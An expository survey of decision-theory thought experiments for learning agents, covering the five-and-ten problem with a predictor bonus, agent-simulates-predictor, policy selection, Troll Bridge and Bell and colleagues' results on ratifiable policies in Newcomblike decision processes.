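Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an ε-greedy agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is a very good judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they thought they could get away with it. The agent may benefit from stealing as a rare exploratory act, because the interviewer may not be able to foresee the theft or may see no point in punishing a single lapse. But if the agent concludes that stealing is a good idea and makes a habit of it, the interviewer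 can see the habit and won't hire the agent.

### Garrabrant's example: a bonus for being predicted to take the $5

Scott Garrabrant's post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* turns this into a variant of the five-and-ten problem. In each round the agent takes either $5 or $10. It also receives a bonus of $100 times the probability that a predictor gave to its taking the $5. The predictor is the agent's own logical inductor, so it knows exactly as much as the agent does. Leaving out a scaling factor, the payoff is

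(amount taken) + 100 × P(the agent takes the $5).

An agent that is certain to take the $5 gets $105 a round, and one that is certain to take the $10 gets $10.

Garrabrant's agent explores by taking any action whose probability, as given by the inductor's prices, is below ε. Suppose ε is 1% and the agent normally takes the $10. If the price of a share in "the agent takes the $5" falls below one cent, the agent takes the $5 and the share pays a dollar. Traders profit by buying shares at such low prices, which pushes the price back up and keeps it around one cent. The inductor learns to predict how often the agent explores, but not when.

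The table gives the payoffs for an agent with a 1% chance of taking the action it does not favour.

| The agent's habit | Forecast probability of the $5 | Payoff when it takes the $5 | Payoff when it takes the $10 | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always the $5 | 99% | $104 | $109 | $104.05 |
| Nearly always the $10 | 1% | $6 | $11 | $10.95 |

Suppose the agent starts with the better habit, taking the $5. About once in a hundred rounds it explores by taking the $10. The forecast for that round is still 99%, so the agent gets $109 instead of $104 and learns that taking the $10 is worth $5 more. It therefore switches to the $10. The inductor's forecast soon falls to 1%, and the agent's average income falls to $10.95. Exploring doesn't lead the agent back to the $5, because when it tries the $5 now, it gets $6 instead of $11.

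The agent's estimates are correct for a single round. Whatever the forecast is, taking the $10 brings $5 more than taking the $5. The agent can look up the forecast, and it uses the same forecast to estimate the value of each action. The size of the bonus therefore has no effect on what the agent learns, and it would switch to the $10 even if the bonus were a million dollars.

This agent follows evidential decision theory and would normally treat its action as evidence of what the predictor forecast. But its exploratory actions provide no evidence about the forecast, so it ends up behaving like a causal decision theorist.

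Exploring itself costs little. An agent that favours the $5 would get $105 a round without exploring and $104.05 with it, a loss of 95 cents. It gains 5 cents on average by sometimes taking the extra $5, and loses $1 because the forecast is 99% instead of 100%. The agent can't detect the $1 loss from its experiments, because the bonus is $1 lower in every round, whether or not it explores in that round. The conclusion it draws from the experiments then costs it another $93.10 a round.

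Exploring less often doesn't solve the problem. *Density Zero Exploration*, which sets out an idea of Garrabrant's, lets exploration become rarer over time but requires an infinite amount of it in total. An agent that explores with probability 1/2ⁿ in round n expects to explore only about once in total, and a rich enough trader can afford to lose one bet against a good action. So an agent that explores too little may never correct a false belief, and one that explores enough learns to take the $10. Always taking the $5 is also not ratifiable, and Bell and colleagues prove that agents that learn action values cannot converge to a non-ratifiable policy.

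### A prisoner's dilemma against an imitator

The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose cooperating costs a player $1 and gives the other player $2, while defecting does neither. Each player gains $1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, but defecting saves a player $1 whatever the other does.

Garrabrant considers an agent facing an opponent that is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. The agent should cooperate, since the opponent will then cooperate too. Suppose both start out cooperating. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent cannot foresee this and still cooperates, so the agent gets $2 instead of $1 and learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and defects as well, and both end up with almost nothing. The agent sees its opponent cooperate less but has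 no evidence that its own choices are responsible. If it now tries cooperating, it loses a dollar and gets nothing back.

### When the predictor is stronger than the agent

Garrabrant notes that the first problem disappears if the predictor is much more powerful than the agent and can foresee when the agent will explore. An agent that explores by taking the $5 then gets $105, because the predictor expected it, and one that explores by taking the $10 gets $10. The agent should learn to take the $5. (Garrabrant writes that it converges to the $10, evidently a slip for the $5.) The agent needs exploration that the predictor can foresee but the agent can't.

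Even this predictor doesn't help if the agent has information that the predictor lacks. In Garrabrant's second example, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and the predictor doesn't. The agent can take $5 or $10 as before, but it can get the bonus only if the coin lands heads, and the bonus depends on how likely the predictor thinks the agent would have been to take the $5 after tails. The agent's choice after heads can't change what it would have done after tails, and there is no bonus after tails, so it learns to take the $10 every time and averages $10. If it took the $10 after heads and the $5 after tails, it would average $57.50, since it would get $110 half the time and $5 the other half.

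Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. People who want to be able to hide that they know something may have to be just as evasive when they know nothing, even though evasiveness then has a downside and no apparent benefit. An agent that could choose its policy before seeing the coin would accept this downside.

### When the agent is stronger than the predictor

In Gary Drescher's *agent-simulates-predictor problem*, the agent has more computing power than Newcomb's predictor, so it can run the predictor's program and find out whether box 2 is full. Once it knows, taking both boxes earns it $1,000 more than taking only box 2. But the predictor can work out by general reasoning that such an agent will take both boxes, so it leaves box 2 empty, and the agent ends up with less money than it would have had with less computing power.

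*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version, credited to Vladimir Slepnev, and a similar case that turns out well. In both cases, the agent and the predictor decide by searching for proofs. The agent looks first for a proof that one of its actions would bring $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds one. One player uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, a stronger system that can prove Peano arithmetic sound, but considers only proofs up to a fixed length.

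If the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has the longer search, the agent takes only box 2 and gets $1,000,000. It can prove that it takes one box exactly when the predictor proves that it does, so it can prove that taking one box brings $1,000,000. It can't prove that anything brings more. If the predictor has the stronger axioms and the agent has the longer search, the agent takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. If box 2 were filled, the agent would discover this in its long search, prove that taking both boxes brings $1,001,000, and take both. If box 2 were empty, it would prove that taking both brings $1,000 and also take both. The predictor can quickly prove that the agent will take both boxes in either case, so it leaves box 2 empty.

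A comment under the post points out that in the second case, the agent's axioms don't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. One could argue that an agent with no good reason to trust the predictor is right to take both boxes. That argument is harder to make for a logical inductor, which can learn from experience to trust a stronger proof system.

*Logical Counterfactuals and Differential Privacy* (Nisan, 2018) restates the problem for logical inductors. The predictor is an earlier stage of the agent's own inductor, and box 2 contains $1,000,000 times the probability that this stage assigned to the agent taking only box 2. If the agent nearly always takes only box 2 and the predictor does not foresee its exploration, taking both boxes seems to yield $1,001,000. The agent then learns to take both, just as Garrabrant's agent learns to take the $10.

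### Predictable exploration

An obvious fix is to make the exploration predictable. In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski (2017) considers replacing the usual source of pseudorandomness with a very predictable one. For example, the agent in Garrabrant's game might take the $5 in every hundredth round. The inductor would learn the schedule and forecast the $5 in those rounds. The agent would then get $105 in those rounds and $10 in the others, which gives it the comparison it needs.

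Demski raises two objections to this. First, the agent also uses the inductor to decide, so it can foresee its own exploration. It may then conclude that the $5 is good only in rounds whose numbers are divisible by a hundred, and nothing corrects that belief because it never takes the $5 in an ordinary round.

The second objection is that other players may exploit an agent whose actions they can foresee. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who sees that the agent is about to cooperate can defect and still take the $2, so the agent would learn that cooperating doesn't pay. In Death in Damascus, the agent dies whichever city it predictably tries. Demski explains in the discussion that this sort of exploration shows what happens when the agent predictably takes an action, but doesn't help the agent discover that it should randomize.

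### Exploring policies instead of actions

Demski answers the second objection by having agents explore policies. Facing a cooperating opponent is a different situation from facing a defecting one, so a player in the prisoner's dilemma can have a policy that bases its probability of cooperating on its estimate of the opponent's. One such policy, which Demski calls NicerBot, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent.

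Take the version of the prisoner's dilemma above and let NicerBot add five percentage points. If the opponent cooperates with probability y, NicerBot cooperates with probability y + 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. The opponent's average payoff is then

2(y + 0.05) − y = y + 0.10,

as long as y is no more than 0.95. The more the opponent cooperates, the more it gets, so it pays to cooperate with someone who is known to be NicerBot. An opponent that always defects costs NicerBot only 5 cents a round. Two NicerBots keep raising their probabilities until both always cooperate.

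If the agent sometimes adopts NicerBot for a round and other players can see this, the sensible ones will cooperate. The agent learns that it does better as NicerBot and starts to use the policy in ordinary rounds as well. A player that explored only the act of cooperating would have learned that it does worse when it cooperates.

This story has gaps, most of which Demski points out. The opponent's payoff peaks at y = 0.95, where it gets $1.05, compared with $1 if it always cooperates. Two NicerBots are therefore not in equilibrium, because either could gain by cooperating a little less, as Demski (2017) acknowledges in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. Agents that use a logical inductor and ordinary exploration will defect against NicerBot, presumably because their own surprise defections go unpunished.

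A shrewder opponent may also refuse to cooperate with NicerBot and hold out for a more generous policy. If it cooperates only when the agent adds 30 percentage points, it can cooperate 70% of the time while the agent always cooperates. The opponent then gets $1.30 a round and the agent gets 40 cents, which is still more than the agent gets from mutual defection. An agent that learns which policies earn more could therefore learn to adopt this one, in effect trained by the opponent's choice of when to cooperate.

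### Deciding from an earlier state of the inductor

Exploring policies doesn't answer the first objection, because the agent could still foresee which policy it was about to explore. Demski suggests that the agent decide using an earlier state of its logical inductor. An agent that could run the inductor for n steps might use only the first log(n), which is about 20 steps if n is a million and the logarithm is base 2. The agent makes its exploration unpredictable from that early state, so when it decides, it still has to take each possibility seriously. Other agents that run their inductors for the full million steps can predict when it will explore.

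On its own, this just makes the agent less intelligent. Demski therefore splits the decision into two stages. The agent first uses the inductor's early state to choose a policy for using the later state's beliefs. It then runs the inductor for the full time and follows the policy. For example, if the early state contains little information about the opponent, the agent can choose the NicerBot policy, and the later state supplies a good estimate of how likely the opponent is to cooperate.

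*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* applies this to several problems, including agent-simulates-predictor, where it works if the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to follow the whole calculation. At that point the agent doesn't know what is in box 2, but it knows that the predictor will respond to its policy, so it commits to taking only box 2. If the predictor fills the box for anyone who is at least 95% likely to take only that box, the agent chooses to do so with a probability just above 95%. With the usual amounts, this earns about $50 more on average than always taking one box. If the money in the box is proportional to the probability, the agent chooses to take only box 2 every time.

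In the early state, the agent sometimes has to be ignorant of very basic facts. Demski imagines an agent whose creator wants it to plant flowers but has given it an unrelated goal. The creator examines the code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Once it knows it exists, it has nothing to gain by planting them. It therefore has to choose its policy before it knows it exists, which may be impossible if it starts with axioms about itself or receives sensory data.

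The main objection is that nobody knows how early the agent should decide. Demski calls the scheme a "dirty trick" and offers no principled way to choose the stage. If the agent decides too early, its beliefs are chaotic, and if it decides too late, it already knows what it needed to ignore. An agent that waits only log(n) steps can handle more problems in the long run than one that waits n/2, but it takes far longer to become sensible. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant raise the related difficulty that an agent can leave its decisions to its earlier self only if that self could foresee every possible situation, whereas real agents have to be able to think of new possibilities.

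Years after the post, Richard Ngo asked in a comment whether an even earlier state could decide how the early state should decide. Martín Soto replied that extra stages help in some cases but leave the same trade-off, because the first state still has to make decisions with very little knowledge. He thinks the problem has no fully general solution, because an agent can't know which information to ignore without first thinking about that information, unless it happens to start with the right beliefs.

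The scheme also works less well when several agents use it. Each wants to settle its policy first, so that the others have to adapt. Demski (2019), in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, describes the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". UDT is updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow whatever policy would have looked best before it learned anything. Choosing a policy is harder than choosing an action, and the race leaves the agents less time to do it. They could learn to predict each other from experience, but that requires observing each other, which each is trying to avoid.

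### Early exploration and Nisan's privacy proposal

Nisan's post instead uses early exploration. The agent makes its final decision with all its knowledge. It uses an early stage only to decide whether to explore and to estimate what would happen if it took an action that it is now nearly certain not to take. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the predictor comes after the early stage and can foresee the exploration. At the early stage, the agent therefore expects to get only $1,000 if it explores by taking both boxes, so its final decision is to take only box 2.

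The drawback is that the early stage lacks information the agent has learned since. Nisan shows this by adding a million-dollar bonus that the agent gets for taking both boxes only if a certain mathematical claim is true. The claim is as likely to be true as false, and the agent can foresee which it is, but even the predictor can't. The agent should take both boxes if the claim is true and only box 2 if it is false.

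Suppose the agent follows this policy. The predictor expects it to take only box 2 half the time, so box 2 contains $500,000. In a round where the claim is false, taking only box 2 is worth $500,000. To value taking both boxes, the agent uses the early stage's estimate, which still assigns the bonus a 50% chance and puts the value at $1,000 + $500,000 = $501,000. The agent therefore takes both boxes, although it knows there is no bonus, so it doesn't follow the policy.

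To fix this, Nisan combines the early stage's ignorance about exploration with the later stage's knowledge of everything else. The agent takes the early stage's estimates of what exploring would earn if the claim were true and if it were false, and weights them by its current probabilities. When the claim is false, taking both boxes is now worth $1,000, and the agent correctly takes only box 2. When the claim is true, taking both is worth $1,501,000 and taking only box 2 is worth $1,000,000, so the agent correctly takes both.

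This works as long as the new knowledge doesn't reveal which action an exploring agent would take. Otherwise, the early stage's answer for the other action becomes meaningless again. Nisan's solution borrows from differential privacy, the study of how to publish useful facts about a group without exposing its members. The agent adds random noise to its new information until the result is independent of the exploratory action, while keeping as much of the information as possible. Nisan sketches a proof that such an agent can do almost as well as the best agent that always takes the same action.

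Nisan later added a warning that the post has "major flaws". The construction maximizes what the noisy signal reveals about the original information once the action is known, but the theorem and the examples need it to maximize what the signal reveals on its own. Nisan also concedes that much depends on which information the agent starts from, and that including a lot of it is not enough. Somebody has to choose the early stage for the agent, although Nisan had hoped that the traders in the inductor would eventually find the noisy signal themselves.

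Even without these flaws, the theorem would be fairly weak. It states only that a suitable logical inductor exists, and the proof constructs one by giving a large budget to a trader who bets that the agent will take the best action. A similarly rich trader who bets differently can keep an agent taking the $5 in the five-and-ten problem. The theorem also compares the agent only with agents that always take the same action, and all such agents die in Death in Damascus.

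### Which predictions should an agent allow?

A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* argues that forced exploration cuts every connection it can between the agent and anything that predicts it. Some of those connections are worth keeping, such as the one with a partner who will cooperate if they can tell that you will, while others are worth cutting, such as the one with Death or with an opponent in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice. The commenter suggests that an agent should choose its policy predictably, but that the actions the policy produces can be easy or hard to predict. In Garrabrant's game, everyone should be able to foresee that the agent will take the $5. In Damascus, everyone can know that the agent will toss a coin, as long as Death can't tell how it will land.

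Demski agreed with this. It fits the earlier calculation of when randomizing is best against a policy-sampling predictor, but that calculation assumes the payoffs are known, and a learning agent has to discover them. The commenter admits that an agent that has never been predictable in some respect may have no good way to learn what would happen if it were. More computing power doesn't necessarily help. A reply under Demski's 2019 post notes that an agent that thinks longer can become too hard to predict and miss a chance to cooperate.

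No general method seems to have emerged since. By 2019 Demski had come to doubt that choosing policies early could solve problems involving several agents. He suggested that an agent might instead learn from experience when to ignore what it knows, but he was unsure whether this would help agents coordinate.

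## Thought experiments with learning agents: exploration that is detected and punished

When a predictor can't foresee exploration, a bad habit can look good, because the agent benefits from surprising the predictor each time it explores. An environment that detects and punishes exploration can instead make a good action look bad. The standard example of this is Troll Bridge.

An agent wants to cross a bridge that has a troll underneath. In the version that *Musings on Exploration* describes, the agent gets 0.5 for staying put and 1 for crossing safely. The troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of its exploration rule, and the agent then gets 0.

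This troll needs to know why the agent is acting, information that none of the four predictors in Newcomb's problem used. The agent can cross in two rounds with the same probabilities and get 1 in the first and 0 in the second if its reasons for crossing differ. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that an agent with an exploration clause has two ways of arriving at any action, and that these may take different amounts of computing time. A troll that measures this time might be able to tell which one the agent used.

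### What the troll costs an ε-greedy learner

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the random pick is equally likely to be either action. The agent then takes its favourite action on purpose in 90% of rounds, and explores by staying in 5% and by crossing in 5%.

| The agent's favourite | Favourite action (90%) | Explores by staying (5%) | Explores by crossing (5%) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.475 |
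| Crossing | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.925 |

A pessimistic agent that initially values crossing at 0.3 crosses only when it explores, about once in twenty rounds, and gets 0 every time. Its estimate for crossing drops towards 0, and it ends up averaging 0.475 a round. An optimistic agent that initially values crossing at 0.8 gets 1 from 18 of every 19 crossings, so its estimate ends up near 0.95 and it keeps crossing.

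On a slot machine, exploration eventually makes an agent's starting belief irrelevant. Here, two agents that follow the same rule but start with different beliefs end up with payoffs that differ by 0.45 a round. The more the pessimist explores, the more confident it becomes in its mistaken belief that crossing is bad, because it sees exactly the data it would see if the bridge always blew up. It could tell the difference only by crossing because it judged crossing best, which it never does.

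A designer could start the agent off with a high estimate of the reward for crossing, but bad luck can undo this. If the agent averages only the rewards it has had from crossing, the starting estimate stops counting after the first try, and the agent gets stuck as soon as punished crossings outnumber successful ones. Each crossing is 18 times as likely to succeed as to be a punished experiment, so the chance of ever getting stuck is 1 in 18, or about 5.6%, if the agent crosses when the two actions are tied. An agent that gives more weight to recent rewards is worse off. If it moves its estimate a third of the way towards each new reward, two punished crossings in a row are enough to make it stuck, which takes about 400 rounds on average.

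### Agents that reason about their own programs

Sam Eisenstat devised the original problem for agents that decide by searching for proofs. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, the agent gets 5 for one action, which corresponds to staying. The other action, which corresponds to crossing, yields 10 if the agent's axioms (Peano arithmetic) are consistent and 0 if they aren't. The agent crosses if it can prove that crossing yields 10, and otherwise stays.

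Inconsistency plays the part of exploration here. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, so they would also prove that crossing pays 10, and the agent would cross for no good reason. As far as anyone knows, Peano arithmetic is consistent and the bridge would hold. The agent nevertheless proves the statement B, "if I cross, I get 0":

1. Suppose B has a proof and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has a proof that crossing pays 10. Together with B, this proves that it doesn't cross.
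3. The axioms can also verify that the agent has the proof that makes it cross, so they prove that it does cross. They are therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll then blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. So if B is provable, B is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, which also trapped the agent in the five-and-ten problem, B is provable.

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which tells the story with different payoffs, does not fault the decision to stay. Consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so an agent that insists on proof can't establish that the bridge is safe. Demski objects that the agent is certain of the explosion when it ought to be unsure. Eisenstat traces the error to the second step, which infers the cause of crossing from the fact of crossing. That inference is logically valid, but it reasons from effect to cause, while the agent needs to know what effects crossing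 would have.

One commenter finds it perfectly sane for the agent to reason that if it crosses, it must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so it had better not cross. Demski answers with the example of a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces mate in four moves. The player reasons that only weak players put their queen in danger, that a weak player would bungle the mate, and that the sacrifice is therefore a mistake. Demski later concedes that this reasoning can be sensible if the player has independent evidence that such moves go with bad play. It is circular if the player judges the move weak only because they expect to bungle what follows, and they expect to bungle it only because they judge the move weak.

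The circularity is clearer in an agent that can weigh risks. Suppose the agent uses probabilities and takes the action with the higher expected payoff, but also has a rule that it crosses if it ever becomes certain that it won't. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent could prove that crossing ends in an explosion, it would have no reason to cross except the rule, so any crossing would end in an explosion. By Löb's theorem again, the agent can therefore prove that crossing ends in an explosion. The proof works for any payoffs that make the explosion worse than staying. If the payoff is 0 for staying, 10 for a safe crossing and minus one millionth for an explosion, the agent still refuses to cross, however unlikely it thought the explosion beforehand.

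Demski extends the argument to agents that explore at random, since a rule that forces any action whose probability is below ε has nearly the same effect as forcing it at random with probability ε. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent is exploring or if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. With the payoffs from the first version, an ε-greedy agent that believes every proof it finds about itself gets 0.475 a round, even if it began as an optimist. An agent built on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop. Demski states this last result without proving it.

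The argument fails if the agent can value crossing highly despite a proof that crossing is bad. The agent might then have crossed for a good reason, so the fourth step fails and no such proof exists. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposes agents that learn from experience to estimate the value of their actions, and whose estimates need not agree with every proof. Demski had not yet managed to construct such an agent. Less rigorous reasoning might also happen to block the argument, but Demski finds this unsatisfying because making the agent's logic more rigorous would normally improve its beliefs, yet here it would ruin its decisions.

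### Why Demski thinks the learner's problem is milder

Demski accepts that the simple learner has a real problem if the environment can detect exploration, but he considers it less serious than the proof-based agent's problem. The proof-based agent refuses to cross the bridge regardless of its initial beliefs, whereas a learner that starts out optimistic gets across.

A harsher troll can remove that difference. Suppose it blows up the bridge whenever the agent's record of successful crossings doesn't justify the attempt. It would then punish a pessimist's first crossing because it is an experiment, and an optimist's because it rests only on a hopeful starting belief. Neither agent can build up a record, because the first success would require one.

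Every learner now fails to cross, but Demski no longer sees anything wrong with the learner, just as people who burn their hand every time they put it in the fire are right to stop. Staying earns 0.5 a round, and no policy does better. The only loss is the 0.025 a round that an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 gives up by continuing to try the bridge. In the original problem, by contrast, the agent seems able to do better by just crossing, since the bridge would hold.

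This ranking is based on how badly the agent reasons. A designer might care more about how likely each problem is to occur, and ranking by likelihood may reverse the order. The proof-based troll threatens only agents that act on proofs about their own programs, and Demski doesn't claim that such cases are common. The simple troll needs only a learner with a separate exploration rule and some way to detect when the learner is exploring. An attacker who corrupts rewards in exploratory rounds does much the same thing as the simple troll.

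### Can a troll target every method of exploring?

*Musings on Exploration* argues that the simple troll example proves too much, because a suitable troll exists for almost every standard bandit method its author checked.

| How the agent explores | When the troll blows up the bridge |
|---|---|
| It sometimes picks an action at random | It crosses because of a random pick |
| It deliberately overrates actions it hasn't tried, and returns to rarely taken ones now and then | It crosses because of either mechanism |
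| It adds a bonus to each action for what the result would teach it | The bonus for crossing is above some threshold |

In the second case, the agent must also start with a low enough estimate of the value of crossing the bridge. The post suggests that even people might fail if the troll punished anyone who crossed because they wanted to try something unusual and see what would happen.

The author concludes that Troll Bridge is an unfair test because randomized trials are one of the best ways to find out what causes what, and this troll sabotages them. An agent that fails to learn here may still learn well elsewhere. That seems right as a defence of exploration in general, but it doesn't help an agent that meets such a troll. The optimist and the pessimist still differ by 0.45 a round, whether or not the troll is fair.

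The author made one exception, for Thompson sampling. An agent using this method keeps a probability for each way the world might be, draws one of these possible worlds at random according to those probabilities, and takes the action that would be best in it. The method has no separate exploration step. In *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi call it a mystery how the method strikes a good balance between exploring and using what it knows, and they offer an explanation.

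A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* argued that a troll can punish Thompson sampling because it still randomizes, drawing its belief about the world at random. The author answered that the troll needs an agent with two reasons for crossing, one to reward and one to punish, and that a Thompson sampler has only one. But the author then conceded that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing wasn't the agent's top-ranked action.

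Suppose a Thompson sampler believes the bridge either always holds or always blows up. If it gives a 30% chance to the bridge holding, it values crossing at 0.3 on average, below the 0.5 for staying, but it still samples the world with the safe bridge in 30% of rounds and crosses. The troll punishes the first attempt, and the agent never tries again. If it starts at 60%, crossing is its top-ranked action, the first attempt succeeds, and it crosses from then on. The starting belief therefore decides the outcome, as it did for the ε-greedy agent. Unlike that agent, a Thompson sampler stops losing reward to exploration once it is certain whether the bridge holds.

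The commenter's troll punishes any random draw, so Thompson sampling does worse against it than a greedy agent with the same beliefs. A greedy agent that is 60% confident that the bridge is safe crosses without a random draw and gets a payoff of 1. The Thompson sampler makes a random draw to decide whether to cross, so the troll blows up the bridge.

### Exploring more and more rarely

Density-zero exploration, in which the exploration rate falls to zero but the rates still sum to infinity, avoids the lasting loss from a constant rate ε. A rate of 1/t in round t meets this definition, but it can fail if the most important rounds are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because the rates in those rounds (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on) add up to only 1. A rich trader in the agent's logical inductor could bet against a good action in just those rounds and lose only a limited amount.

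The full scheme considers every set X of rounds that an efficient program can pick out. It gives each set a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1, and makes sure that the agent explores with probability at least p(X)/k in the kth round of X. The total for each set is then at least

p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …),

which is infinite, while the overall rate still falls towards zero.

Against the troll, lowering the exploration rate over time only reduces the agent's losses from exploring. At a rate of 1/t, a pessimist crosses about seven times in a million rounds and loses about 3.6, so its average is almost exactly 0.5. All seven crossings fail, as would any later exploratory ones. An optimist that keeps crossing approaches an average of 1, so the gap between the two grows from 0.45 to 0.5. The optimist is also in more danger, because it now explores most at the beginning, when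 its estimates are easiest to overturn. At this rate it always explores in the first round, and half the time it crosses and gets 0. If it estimates the value of crossing by a plain average of past rewards, that estimate then stays at 0.

Rare exploration also has drawbacks when there is no troll. To estimate the average reward from an action, an agent in effect divides by how often it takes the action, and *Musings on Exploration* notes that this magnifies small errors. An error of 0.001 becomes 0.1 for an action that the agent takes 1% of the time. Some actions, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, are also too dangerous to try even once. Demski imagines a button that destroys the world. If the total amount of exploration is infinite, the agent will eventually press the button, however slow its exploration schedule is.

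### Exploring at every step of reasoning

An agent with a logical inductor could explore at each stage of its reasoning, not only when it makes its final decision. If the troll punishes exploration at stage n, the agent might cross safely when it explores at stage n − 1 and learn that the bridge can hold. This proposal is only a sketch, and it assumes that the troll watches a single stage. A troll that punishes exploration at any stage would still prevent the agent from learning that the bridge can hold.

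The proposal may also be counterproductive, because exploring at every stage makes it harder for the troll to see that the agent is crossing for a good reason. The agent wants the troll to see this, and the commenter on *Predictable Exploration* who wanted agents to keep their useful links to predictors counts the link to the troll as one of them.

### Exploring only when the information is worth its price

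*Musings on Exploration* proposes dropping forced exploration. The agent should try an action only if it believes the action is not an irreversible trap and expects to gain more from what it learns than it loses by trying. Demski also prefers this approach.

Say the agent has 100 rounds and thinks there is a 20% chance that crossing always yields 1 and an 80% chance that it always yields 0. Trying the bridge once instead of staying put lowers its expected payoff by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If the bridge holds, the agent gains 0.5 in each of the other 99 rounds, so the information is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 99 = 9.9, and the agent crosses. A troll that punishes curiosity blows up the bridge, and the agent stays put for the remaining 99 rounds and earns 49.5. The ε-greedy pessimist would average 47.5, and an agent confident from the beginning would earn 100.

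So the curious agent runs one failed experiment instead of failing repeatedly, but it ends up with the same false belief. An agent that suspected a troll could skip the experiment, but it would still cross only if it already thought the bridge was more likely than not to hold for someone who crossed without curiosity.

An agent of this kind may also explore too little when there is no troll. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) explains that if one wrong action can do permanent damage, an agent that acts optimally on its beliefs avoids the actions it considers dangerous, and so may never learn that some of them are safe. Thompson sampling is random enough to overcome this, but an agent that discovers a trap by falling into it can't undo the damage.

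The post's answer is to let the agent defer to a human whenever it suspects a trap. Once the agent knows more, it can usually find evidence about a danger without running into it, for example by testing a small bomb in an uninhabited area. One commenter doubts that this is always possible, because a theory might predict everything correctly until a mistake becomes irreversible. Still, advice could work well against the simple troll. If a trustworthy person persuades the agent that the bridge is sound, the agent crosses because it thinks crossing is best, and the troll leaves the bridge standing.

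The post predicts that an agent able to rewrite itself would delete its exploration rule, because it would judge a random action to be worse than the best one. A commenter replies that the agent might see that it needs the rule to judge its options at all, and so keep it but learn to switch it off for problems like Troll Bridge. To do that, the agent would have to know that it was facing a troll, which it can't learn from its experiments.

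The same difficulty arises if the environment rewards exploration. Demski describes a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and possibly $10 in the large one. The agent believes the predictor fills the large box only for someone who takes it alone as an experiment. Eisenstat once argued that this belief was perfectly reasonable. Each time the agent experiments, it finds the $10, as it expected, and goes back to taking both boxes.

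## Proofs about learners whose rewards depend on their policy

The agents in these stories learn how much reward an action brings under one policy, then change that policy because of what they learned. Each story is about a particular agent and opponent, but Bell and colleagues prove what can happen to a wide class of ordinary learners when the environment reacts to their policy.

### Newcomblike decision processes

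A Newcomblike decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The transition and reward functions depend on the whole policy as well as the state and action, and they also cover actions that the policy never takes. The model therefore specifies what an agent that is certain to take only box 2 ("one-boxing") would earn if it took both of Newcomb's boxes ("two-boxing").

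In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, box 1 contains 5 and box 2 contains 10 or nothing. A policy-sampling predictor fills box 2 with probability p, where p is the agent's own probability of one-boxing. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10p, so the value of the policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Value of the policy |
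|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Two-boxing is better by 5 in every row, yet the policy gets worse as the agent does it more often.

### Which policies can a learner settle on?

A value-based learner estimates each action's value and chooses actions by applying a rule to those estimates. Bell and colleagues assume that, in the long run, the learner almost always takes an action whose estimate is the highest or very close to it. They also assume that if its policy converges, its estimates approach the true averages under that policy. The usual learning methods satisfy the second assumption if the learner tries every action infinitely often, its learning rates are suitable, and the process is continuous, meaning a small change in the policy makes only a small change in rewards and transitions.

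Such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one where every action it takes with positive probability is best given that policy. If its policy instead converged to one that takes action A with positive probability although action B is worth d more under that policy, there would be a contradiction. The learner's estimates approach the true averages, so from some round on, B's estimate would exceed A's by at least d/2, and the probability of taking A would fall to zero. Bell and colleagues call such policies strongly ratifiable and prove that every continuous process has at least one.

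The proof needs exploration because a learner that has stopped trying B may never correct its estimate of B. Without endless exploration, the limit only has to be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions the policy takes with positive probability earn the same average reward. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable because it takes only one action in each situation.

In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to two-box every time. A learner that explores forever and settles on a policy therefore ends up with 5 a round, half of the 10 it could have had by one-boxing. If it kept one-boxing by habit and explored with probability ε, exploring would reduce its reward by only 5ε a round. But what it learns from exploring leads it to two-box, and it then loses 5 a round however small ε is. One-boxing is weakly ratifiable, so a learner that stopped exploring while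 it was still one-boxing could keep its 10. The size of the loss depends on the payoffs, and with the traditional $1,000 and $1,000,000 it is 99.9% instead of half.

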